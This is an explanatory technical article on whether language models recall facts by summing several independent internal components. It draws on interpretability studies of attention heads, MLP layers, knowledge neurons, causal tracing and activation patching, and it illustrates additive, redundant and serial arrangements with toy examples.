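# Whether language models assemble factual answers from several independent components

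## What happens inside a language model when it completes a factual sentence?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Developers train it on large amounts of text, adjusting its weights (the numbers that govern its calculations) until the probabilities fit what people wrote. After training, the weights contain a good deal of factual information. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", a model of moderate size ranks "Italy" first, although the prompt never mentions Italy. Researchers call this factual recall. They divide a fact into a subject (the Colosseum), a relation (is in the country of) and an object (Italy).

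*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) argues that when a language model completes a sentence about which country the Colosseum is in, several components working in different ways each raise the score of "Italy", and their sum makes it the top-ranked answer. On an older view, a single small group of weights holds the link between the Colosseum and Italy. Whether the paper is right, and how independent the contributions are, matters to anyone who wants to change a single fact in a model without retraining it. Changing the weights in one place would be enough if the fact were stored there, but if several components raise "Italy", changing one leaves the others as they were. Some of these components may also raise the names of countries in answer to any question about countries, in which case changing them would disturb other facts.

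### From tokens to vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens. A token may be a whole word or a fragment, and each model splits text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a browser tool that lets non-specialists experiment on a model's internals. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or, in large models, tens of thousands of numbers. This starting vector is called the token's embedding.

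The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Earlier layers affect later ones through this stream, which does no processing itself.

A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. At the final token of the prompt, "of", a head computes a weight for each token so far, multiplies the vector at each of those positions by a fixed matrix, and adds the weighted sum to the residual stream at "of". Separate matrices determine which positions a head copies from and what it copies. A position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions, so the vector at the last token of "Colosseum" cannot depend on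 the word "country", which comes afterwards. Anything the early layers add there about the Colosseum is therefore the same whichever relation follows.

The second part, the MLP layer, transforms the vector at each position separately. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives the idealised example of the name "Michael Jordan". A first matrix multiplication produces a strong response when the vector carries both "Michael" and "Jordan". An activation function then suppresses weak or accidental responses. A second multiplication turns the strong response into an addition to the residual stream that can carry associations such as basketball or the Chicago Bulls. For simplicity, Beckmann gives each such pattern its own neuron, but real models spread patterns over many neurons.

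In an idealised account of the Colosseum example, MLP layers at the subject's last token add information about Italy, Rome and whatever else the training text associated with the building. Attention heads at "of" later copy some of that information to their own position, and the model turns the result into a prediction. Causal tracing, an experiment that restores chosen parts of a damaged run, provided much of the evidence for the first half of this account. The dispute over separate contributions begins with the second half.

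### The answer as a sum

Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, the final vector at "of" is a plain sum. For a model with 32 layers:

z = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₃₂ + m₃₂

Here e is the embedding of "of", a₁ is the output of the first layer's attention heads at that position, m₁ is the output of that layer's MLP, and so on for the later layers. Each attention term is the sum of its heads' outputs. Attention is usually written as joining the heads' results end to end before one large multiplication, but Elhage and colleagues showed that this is mathematically the same as running the heads separately and adding their outputs.

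To get from z to a prediction, the model holds one further vector u for every token in its vocabulary. It rescales z by dividing by a number σ, then takes the dot product with each u: it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is the token's logit, its score before conversion to a probability. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the score for "Italy" comes apart into pieces:

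logit(Italy) = (e·u + a₁·u + m₁·u + … + a₃₂·u + m₃₂·u) / σ

Each piece of the score comes from one component. A head whose piece is +1.2 raised the score of "Italy" by 1.2, and a head with a negative piece lowered it. Researchers call this method direct logit attribution. It measures each component's direct contribution to the final score but leaves out its effects through the input of later components.

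The architecture guarantees that the components' shares add up to the score, even if a single head supplies nearly all of it. To show that the model combines several independent components, we need evidence that many of the shares are large, that they come from components doing different things, and that each would stay much the same if the others changed.

A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total over the vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers usually subtract the average logit or compare "Italy" with a particular rival such as "France". Softmax also makes probability a poor measure of how much each component contributes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point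 out that a component adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Adding 2 multiplies a token's odds by about 7.4, so the same addition lifts a probability of 0.2% to roughly 1.5% and a probability of 20% to roughly 65%.

The answers a model ranks below its first choice hint at how different components contribute to that choice. Chughtai and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, an openly available model, and put "Fact:" in front of each prompt because it slightly improved performance. For the Colosseum, the model ranked "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. "Egypt" came 14th, "Greece" 16th and "ancient" 34th. Some components seem to have raised countries in general, which would explain why Albania ranked high despite having no connection to the building. Others seem to have raised things associated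 with the Colosseum, such as Rome. "Italy" belongs to both groups. Chughtai and colleagues sort the contributing components into four kinds.

### What the final rescaling does to the shares

σ is roughly the typical magnitude of the entries of z, so it depends on every component. Elhage and colleagues set this normalisation aside in their analysis because it is a linear step "up to a variable scaling". This is harmless when describing a single run, because the model divides every share by the same σ and the shares keep their proportions.

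Removing a component can change the logit by an amount different from that component's share, because the removal also changes σ. Suppose component A contributes 6 before rescaling, component B contributes 4 and everything else contributes 2, with σ equal to 2. The shares are 3, 2 and 1, and the logit is 6. Removing A shrinks the vector, and σ falls to, say, 1.6. The remaining shares grow to 2.5 and 1.25, so the logit falls by 2.25 to 3.75, although A's share was 3.

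*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measures this gap for every attention head in GPT-2 Small. It compares direct logit attribution, which keeps the original normalisation scale σ, with the change in the logit after subtracting the head's output from the final vector and letting σ adjust. Over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, the two differed on average by 49% of the size of the true change (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). In a version of the model fine-tuned without normalisation layers, the gap was exactly zero, which shows that the rescaling causes it. The 49% is an average over all heads and all sorts of text, so it does not give the error for one strong contributor on a factual prompt.

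*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect of removing each head on the 2% of tokens where that head had its largest direct effect. Removing a head nearly always shrank the final vector, and the rescaling alone then offset around 30% of the head's effect on average. The paper describes this quantity as noisy and hard to summarise, and computing the average required capping extreme values. Even so, a share of 3 is better read as a description of what happened in one run than as a prediction of how much would be lost by deleting the component.

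### Looking inside and intervening

The logit lens, an older method related to direct logit attribution, applies the final rescaling and the vocabulary vectors to the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. It can show which tokens the intermediate vector already resembles, but not whether later layers use that resemblance. In some models, it fails to show even this resemblance. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often just the input token. They trained a small correction for each layer, which gave much more reliable readings.

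Researchers have to interfere with a component to find out what it causes. In ablation, they replace its output with zeros, its average output over many texts, or its output on an unrelated prompt, and see what changes. Ablation can show that the answer depends on a component, but not which information the component supplied. A head that matters for the Colosseum prompt might carry the identity of the building, the fact that the sentence is in English, or the fact that the sentence states a location.

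Activation patching narrows down which components produce a factual answer. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, saves a component's output, and inserts it into a run on a second prompt that differs in a single respect. Swapping between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" tests where the model processes the landmark. Swapping between "in the city of" and "in the country of" tests where it selects which fact about the landmark to produce. Patching can show that a component carries the difference between two prompts, but not how the model handles what they have in common. For example, a component that makes every country's name more likely would behave identically for the Colosseum and the Louvre, so an experiment that swaps only landmarks would miss it.

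In one demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues, the lens and the patch gave different answers. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 vector at "Tower". When they copied that vector into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The vector evidently contained more information than its top token showed, and the later layers produced the answer that fitted "city".

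The direction of a patch also determines what it tests. Inserting an output from the intact run into a run with the wrong subject tests whether that output is enough to restore the answer. Inserting a wrong output into the intact run tests whether the model needs the right one. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Corrupting one leaves the answer unchanged because the other still produces it, so a search for necessary components finds neither. Restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the answer back. If the model needs both components together, corrupting either one removes the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Testing in only one direction can therefore miss all the sources of a fact that has several.

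### Direct and total effect

Direct logit attribution measures a component's direct effect on a logit, while ablation measures its total effect. For example, if component A adds 2 to the logit of "Italy" and component B, in a later layer, adds 1, then A's direct effect is 2, ignoring the rescaling. This is A's own contribution with everything else held fixed. A's total effect is the drop in the logit when an experimenter removes A and lets B's output change in response, so it also depends on B.

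| B's response when A is gone | B's contribution | Logit of "Italy" | Direct effect of A | Total effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Falls away, because B relied on A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Grows and makes up part of the loss | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the total and direct effects of every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, holding σ fixed for the direct effect. The direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers, even though removing a component might be expected to damage others that rely on it and so make the total effect larger. The two measures correlated poorly in all but the late layers. The case in the bottom row of the table, which researchers call self-repair, is therefore common in factual recall, and a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component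 was idle.

If patching one head moves the logit by 0.5, neither quantity shows whether it would still do so after someone had altered an earlier head. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one component at a time generally cannot answer this question, because such experiments hardly ever produce states in which two components have changed separately. The remedy is to change the earlier head and then measure the later head's effect again. The three researchers did this in GPT-2 small for two heads that help the model choose between names in sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". In the median run, the later head's effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size. That is reassuring for those two heads, but they handle names already in the prompt. Someone editing a fact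 in a model needs the same measurement on components that recall facts.

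## Why did researchers think each fact had one location?

The idea that each fact has one location came from experiments published between 2020 and 2022, mostly on MLP layers. These layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, and their arithmetic resembles a table lookup.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, worked out this resemblance. If the rows of an MLP layer's first matrix are k₁, k₂ and so on, and the rows of its second are v₁, v₂ and so on, then the layer's output for an input vector x is, leaving out constant terms:

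MLP(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … + f(x·kₙ)vₙ

Here f is the activation function, which turns negative numbers into zero. The better a key k matches the input, the more of its value v the layer adds to the residual stream. Each key and its value make up one neuron. If a single key matched the Colosseum and its value made "Italy" a more likely output, one neuron would hold the fact that the Colosseum is in Italy.

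To find out what the keys match, the researchers studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. They picked ten keys per layer at random and collected the 25 sentence openings from the training text that gave each key its largest coefficients. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these openings and found at least one for each of the 160 keys. A key in layer 6 responded to military passages ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows. Lower-layer keys mostly matched repeated wording, while upper-layer keys more often matched topics.

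The researchers checked whether the token that each value raised most was also the next token in its key's strongest example. In the first ten layers, this almost never happened. In the upper layers, the rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing, but most values still had no obvious next word to predict.

Neither test used facts, and another result in the same paper counts against the idea of one memory per answer. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's top token did not match the top token of any of its values, so the layer's prediction came from a mixture. When one value did match, the token was often a common word such as "the" or "of". Researchers still use the key-value interpretation, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025),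 but the formula alone does not show how many neurons a fact needs.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind particular facts. They used BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks, and prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". For each neuron, they raised the activation from zero to its normal value w and added up the resulting changes in P, the probability of the correct answer:

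score = w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα = P(w) − P(0)

Dai and colleagues give the integral. The right-hand side follows by calculus and shows that the score is how much the model's probability would drop if that one neuron were silenced. Like any test that silences one component at a time, it can miss neurons that can compensate for each other.

Some high-scoring neurons might respond to the wording of a prompt rather than to the fact, so the researchers scored neurons on several phrasings of each fact, with an average of about nine phrasings per relation. For each phrasing they kept neurons that scored more than a fifth of the maximum, then discarded those that did not recur in enough phrasings. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The researchers adjusted the recurrence threshold for each relation until the average fell between two and five, so the small number is not in itself evidence of localisation.

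The effects of changing the chosen neurons are better evidence. Setting them to zero cut the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31.17%. Zeroing neurons selected by how active they were cut it by only 1.47%. The knowledge neurons were also fairly specific to individual facts. Two facts with different relations shared 0.09 of them on average, and two with the same relation shared 1.23. But zeroing them left most of the answer's probability intact. A 29% cut lowers a probability of 50% to about 35%, so most of the support for the answer came from elsewhere in the model.

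Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". By the measures they used, grammar was about as localised as facts, and in the same upper layers. Silencing the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely, but it did the same to "scattered", which has no grammatical number but usually comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold patterns of word use, not knowledge.

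The grammar result shows that the method can find a handful of influential neurons even for things that aren't facts, though it doesn't rule out localised facts. Suppressing the grammar neurons also had a limited effect, reversing the model's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases.

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) challenged this view more directly by applying the scoring method to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. Balogh selected the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons each appeared in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts, even though the answers were as unrelated as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer in 17 of the 20 prompts, and by 8.0 percentage points on average across all 20. Balogh concludes that these neurons store no facts and instead adjust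 a prediction that attention has already supplied, largely by pushing it towards common words such as "the" and "in".

The increase is puzzling because silencing a neuron with a high positive score on its own should lower the answer's probability. Either the 20 neurons interact strongly when silenced together, or the ranking included neurons with large negative scores. The recurrence of the same neurons is a more reliable finding, and it conflicts with the near-zero overlap that Dai and colleagues reported. The difference could come from the model, the layer or the number of neurons selected, and Balogh leaves open whether BERT's knowledge neurons are also general-purpose. A study of the last layer also cannot rule out storage in the middle layers, which the next line of evidence suggested.

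### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, damaged a model's information about the subject and looked for internal vectors that could repair the answer. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save every internal vector. The expected answer is "Seattle".
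2. Run it again after adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of ordinary embeddings, enough to obscure which building the prompt is about.
3. Repeat the noised run, but put the saved vector back at one token and one layer. Let the remaining layers carry on from there.

The effect of restoring a vector, which Meng and colleagues call its indirect effect, is the gain in the probability of the correct answer o:

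indirect effect = P(o, noised with one vector restored) − P(o, noised)

They averaged this over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, completed correctly. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, from about 27% to a little over 8%. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss.

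Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also brought the answer back, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them. The effect of restoring vectors also peaked at the subject in the middle layers, which was a new finding.

The researchers then restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention separately. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. They also restored a vector at the subject while holding the MLP outputs at that token to their noised values. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, but restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as before. A clean vector early in the model evidently helps because the middle MLP layers process it.

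Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They found similar patterns in GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion. They also showed that changing one MLP matrix with their editing method, ROME, could make the model produce a new fact, even when the prompt was reworded. These results were the strongest case for localisation because two kinds of intervention pointed to the same region in several models, and an edit there worked.

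### What the windows imply

The 6.6-point peak comes from restoring the MLP outputs of ten adjacent layers centred on layer 17, about a fifth of the model. Meng and colleagues restored ten layers at a time because the effects of restoring single MLP outputs were "generally negligible".

The 8.7 points come from restoring a single vector, the residual stream at layer 15, which contains the contributions of all the earlier layers. Neither figure is therefore evidence that one layer can supply the fact alone. Meng and colleagues reached the same conclusion, suggesting that the decisive information builds up across layers.

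Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much restoring a window of adjacent layers together increases the peak effect. They restored MLP layers one at a time in GPT-2 XL, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the total with the effect of restoring those layers together. The peak from restoring layers together was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed effects for windows of three, five and ten layers, respectively. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

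Zhang and Nanda suggest that a window may keep damaged information from re-entering through neighbouring layers, or that several layers may together do something none does alone. Some of the excess could also come from measuring in probabilities, because equal increases in a logit do not raise the probability equally.

The type of damage also affects the results. Using 145 pairs of prompts, Zhang and Nanda swapped one real subject for another, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, instead of adding noise. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping, and with swapping the middle layers no longer stood out clearly. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it never encountered in training. However, they do not dismiss the noise results as an illusion, and swapping gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks.

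Even the importance of the last subject token depends partly on the measure. In their experiments with noise, Zhang and Nanda summed the effects at each position over layers. The total at the last subject token was 1.74 times the total at the subject's middle tokens when they measured probability, but 0.77 times when they measured the logit difference between the right answer and a rival.

Averages also hide facts that do not follow the pattern. Meng and colleagues found that the decisive token in "Windows Media Player" was "Windows", the first word. Niu and colleagues found many factual prompts with no clear split between an early site on the subject and a late one at the end of the prompt. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that attention matters more for factual recall than the MLP layers do in Qwen-based models.

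### Enrichment, propagation and extraction

Causal tracing shows where restored information can repair an answer, but not how the model gets from the subject to the object. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this process in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly. They describe three steps. First, early layers add information about the subject to the vector at its last token, which the researchers call subject enrichment. Second, information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt. Third, attention heads at that token extract the object from the enriched subject.

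To trace how information moves, the researchers blocked the last token's attention to chosen earlier tokens by setting it to zero, then measured how much the probability of the answer fell. They did this across nine adjacent layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in one layer could otherwise pass through the next. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the end of the prompt before the critical information about the subject does. The order was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence.

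To measure enrichment, the researchers applied the logit lens to the vector at the last subject token and took the top 50 tokens. After removing common words, they counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share of matching tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The average of the subject's starting embeddings gave only 4.1%, so the model's layers had added most of this information. Zeroing ten adjacent MLP layers early in the model cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

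This fits how transformers process text. Because the relation comes after the subject, the model has to load many possible answers at the subject and select among them later. The logit lens gives only a rough picture of early layers, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge. Zeroing the MLP layers gives stronger evidence than the word lists, although this result also comes from a window of layers rather than a single layer.

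To study extraction, the researchers looked for layers where the model's eventual answer was the top token in the attention output at the last position. They found at least one such layer for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. When attention extracted the answer, that answer had an average rank of about 1,000 in the subject vector, so attention was not just passing along the vector's strongest candidate. When attention received subject vectors from early layers, before enrichment had finished, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

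### Storing, reading out and changing a fact

People often conflate three claims about localisation: that a model stores a fact in one place, that it reads the fact out in one place, and that one place is best for changing it. Each could be true without the others.

Meng and colleagues conjectured that a model could store a fact equally well in any one of the middle MLP layers, so even they did not tie each fact to one particular layer. Attention heads may also store facts. Geva and colleagues examined the heads' weights and found that in 30.2% of extraction cases in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head already mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer. Such a head supplies part of the fact itself, in addition to copying what the MLP layers wrote.

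The best recent evidence for a very small location is about the subjects of facts. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched Qwen2.5-7B for neurons that responded consistently to one person or place across different prompts. For 99% of 200 well-known subjects, the best candidate was in the first six layers. Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 reduced the model's recall score for facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test.

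Yona and colleagues also tried the reverse. They replaced a subject's name with "X", gave that position an average subject vector, and switched on the subject's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer when given the name, the correct answer was among the top five tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another subject's neuron. Results in the other six models they studied were weaker. Multiplying by −3 reverses a neuron's contribution, a harsher intervention than removing it, so the recall test does not show how well the model would perform without the neuron. A neuron that gives access to many facts about Obama identifies him rather than storing the link between him and any one object.

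Reading out the answer seems even less concentrated. Geva and colleagues found that in GPT-2 XL, an average of 2.15 attention layers per prompt had the eventual answer as their top token. They also found subject-to-answer mappings in attention weights, spread over 150 heads. Their layer count leaves out any component that raised the answer's score by too little to make it the top token.

Successfully editing a fact at one layer does not show that the model originally stored the fact there. Later layers receive whatever the edited layer writes to the residual stream, so a large enough addition can outweigh what the other layers supply. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that a layer's causal-tracing result for a fact barely predicted how well an edit to that layer would work.

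## What does it mean for an answer to be the sum of independent parts?

Geva and colleagues found that more than one attention layer typically reads out the eventual answer. Those layers could be duplicating each other, carrying out successive stages of one calculation, or adding different evidence for the same answer. Chughtai and colleagues argue that models mostly add different evidence. They call recall additive if it meets three conditions:

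1. Several components directly raise the logit of the correct object, measured against the average logit, and do so independently of one another.
2. The components differ in kind, meaning that they raise noticeably different sets of tokens.
3. Their contributions reinforce each other on the correct object, even if no component ranks it first on its own.

In the Colosseum example, "Rome" fits only the subject, "Albania" fits only the relation, and "Italy" fits both. If some components raise the scores of all words associated with the subject and others raise the scores of all possible answers to the relation, "Italy" gets both increases, while "Rome" and "Albania" get one each. Adding the increases then singles out "Italy", and no component needs to combine the subject with the relation.

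The definition covers only the last step of recall, in which components write to the final position. A head that copies facts from the subject's vector still depends on the earlier MLP layers that put them there. The independence is between components at the last step, such as a head that reads the subject and a head that reads the relation.

### Is additivity trivial?

Every transformer's logits are a sum, but this does not make all recall additive. A model in which one head supplies nearly all of the score for "Italy" fails the first condition.

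The first condition excludes little else because it sets no minimum size for a contribution. In a model with hundreds of heads, several are likely to have positive shares by chance. The condition's main requirement is that the components contribute independently, which cannot be established from the shares in a single run.

The second condition is the most substantive. It rules out a model that becomes more confident by adding two copies of the same component, which Chughtai and colleagues explicitly exclude. It also makes a falsifiable prediction: the components behind a correct answer should also raise the scores of recognisable wrong answers, some related only to the subject and others only to the relation.

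The third condition is less strict than it appears, because any two positive contributions reinforce each other. The phrase "even if" allows components to be insufficient alone but doesn't require it. Chughtai and colleagues treat each component in their example as insufficient alone, and this stricter reading is more informative.

Whether a component contributes to an answer also depends on which tokens are compared. A component that raises the scores of all countries equally increases the score of "Italy" relative to the average token, but doesn't affect the difference between "Italy" and "Spain". Chughtai and colleagues point out that an earlier study of sentences about John and Mary compared the two names with each other, so it left out whatever made the model favour names over other words.

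### Two toy examples

To illustrate the definition, Chughtai and colleagues imagine a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. It could memorise the multiples of 6, which would not be additive. Alternatively, one component could add 1 to the score for "true" when the number is divisible by 2, another could add 1 when it is divisible by 3, and a constant bias could subtract 1.5. The model would then answer "true" if the total is above zero.

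| Number | Divisible by 2 | Divisible by 3 | Bias | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | false |
| 4 | +1 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | false |
| 9 | 0 | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | false |
| 12 | +1 | +1 | −1.5 | +0.5 | true |

The two components respond to different properties and neither is enough alone, but their sum gives the right answer for every whole number.

A language model can choose between words without such a bias, because the correct word only has to score higher than the others. In this invented example, the candidates are "Italy", "Rome" and "Spain". A subject component adds 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", and a relation component adds 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Spain". Softmax converts the total scores into the probabilities in the last column.

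| Active components | Italy | Rome | Spain | Probability of "Italy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Subject only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 47% |
| Relation only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 47% |
| Both | 4 | 2 | 2 | 79% |

Each component alone leaves "Italy" tied with a rival, but together they put it clearly ahead. If a second copy of the subject component replaces the relation component, "Italy" and "Rome" both reach 4, and the probability of "Italy" is just under 50%. The second condition matters because further copies would raise "Rome" as much as "Italy", so the probability of "Italy" could never pass 50%.

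### Redundancy and serial computation

Two other arrangements involve several components: redundancy, where either component would be enough to produce the answer, and serial computation, where one component depends on another's output. Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up example of serial computation, in which a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron that responds to the two words together raises the score of "Prize". The head is essential, but it adds nothing directly to that score.

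Removing the components separately and then together would distinguish the three arrangements. Suppose the logit of "Italy" is 4 when components A and B are both present and 0 when both are missing. These invented results show the pattern to expect:

| Arrangement | Logit without A | Logit without B | Logit without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Redundant | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Serial | 0 | 0 | 0 |

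If two components contribute additively to an answer, the loss from removing both equals the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. The combined loss is larger than that sum if the components are redundant, and smaller if one component works on the output of the other.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on GPT-2 small. They classified connections between components as AND, where the receiving component needs all its inputs; OR, where one input is enough; or ADDER, where each input contributes separately. They searched for important connections twice, first by corrupting an intact run and then by restoring a corrupted one. They classified a connection as ADDER if both searches found it, as AND if only the first did, and as OR if only the second did.

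They then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. For AND, removing two had about the same effect as removing one. For OR, removing one had little effect. For ADDER, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. ADDER connections also contributed the most to the output.

The model chose between names already in the prompt, so these results do not show how it recalls facts. The ADDER category also does not match additive recall exactly. Two identical heads that each add 2 to "Italy" would pass the removal test but fail the second condition of Chughtai and colleagues. To rule out identical heads, an experimenter should also check which rival answers are close after each removal. In the invented Colosseum example, removing the subject component leaves "Italy" tied with "Spain", and removing the relation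 component leaves it tied with "Rome". Removing one of two identical components would not change which rivals are close.

Whether components look additive also depends on the measure. In that example, removing either component lowers the probability of "Italy" by 32 percentage points, but removing both lowers it by 45, not the 64 you would get by adding the separate drops. Measured in probabilities, two perfectly additive components would therefore look partly serial. Checking only whether "Italy" still ranks first can instead make them look redundant, because an answer with a wide lead stays first after either removal. Heimersheim and Nanda add that with rank-based measures, all the credit can go to whichever contributor pushes the answer over the threshold.

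Self-repair can also make an additive arrangement look more redundant than it is. Path patching is more precise because it changes what one component passes to a single later component while leaving its other effects alone. Corrupting the path from A to B should change B's contribution to "Italy" if B depends on A, and make no difference if they are independent.

### Where a model could store the parts

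The transformer architecture does not require a model to recall facts additively. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that a one-layer transformer can store the same facts in two quite different ways. In their task, each prompt contains one subject token and one relation token among irrelevant tokens, and the model must produce the matching answer. Perfect accuracy is possible if the number of either attention parameters or MLP parameters grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts, leaving out logarithmic factors and some conditions on the sizes of the parts.

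When attention stores the facts, the model is additive. One head attends to the subject token, and its value and output matrices, which determine what it copies, turn that token into a mixture of all the subject's answers. Another head does the same for the relation. Each head adds between 0.8 and 1.2 to the score of every answer in its mixture and at most 0.2 to the score of any other token. The correct answer is in both mixtures, so it scores at least 1.6, while any other token is in at most one and scores no more than 1.4.

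When the MLP stores the facts, attention only brings the subject and relation vectors together, and the MLP looks up the pair. Nearly all the answer's score comes from one component, so this version fails the first condition even though it is equally accurate. Determining whether a real model is additive therefore requires experiments.

Nichani and colleagues also trained small transformers on random facts. With 32 subjects and 32 relations, models with fewer MLP parameters could still reach nearly 100% accuracy if they had more attention parameters, provided that attention was large enough to pick out the relevant tokens. These experiments measured only accuracy, so they do not show which of the two methods the trained models used.

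*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) deals with the same freedom in practice. The researchers gave a transformer an MLP that already contained the facts, then trained the transformer to answer with them. Because the transformer could instead memorise the facts in its attention weights, they needed a separate measure of whether it was using the MLP. One set of changes that ensured it used the MLP included removing the residual connections and fixing the attention layer's value and output matrices to pass vectors on unchanged.

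The attention-only proof assumes that no two relations share an answer. This holds for presidents and capitals, but not for country of birth and country of citizenship. Suppose one person was born in Poland and is a French citizen, while another was born in France and is a Polish citizen. The first person's contribution is the same for both questions, so to get both answers right, "was born in" must favour Poland over France more than "is a citizen of" does. The second person requires the opposite. Fixed contributions from the subject and the relation therefore cannot answer all four questions, however large they are, so the relation has to affect what the model takes from the subject.

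Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, study this harder case, in which all relations draw on the same set of answers. They prove that the facts can be stored in the subjects' embeddings. Each embedding contains one block of numbers per relation, and a small MLP selects the block for the relation being asked about. A set of attention heads, one per relation, can select the block instead. The embedding's length needs to grow only with the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects.

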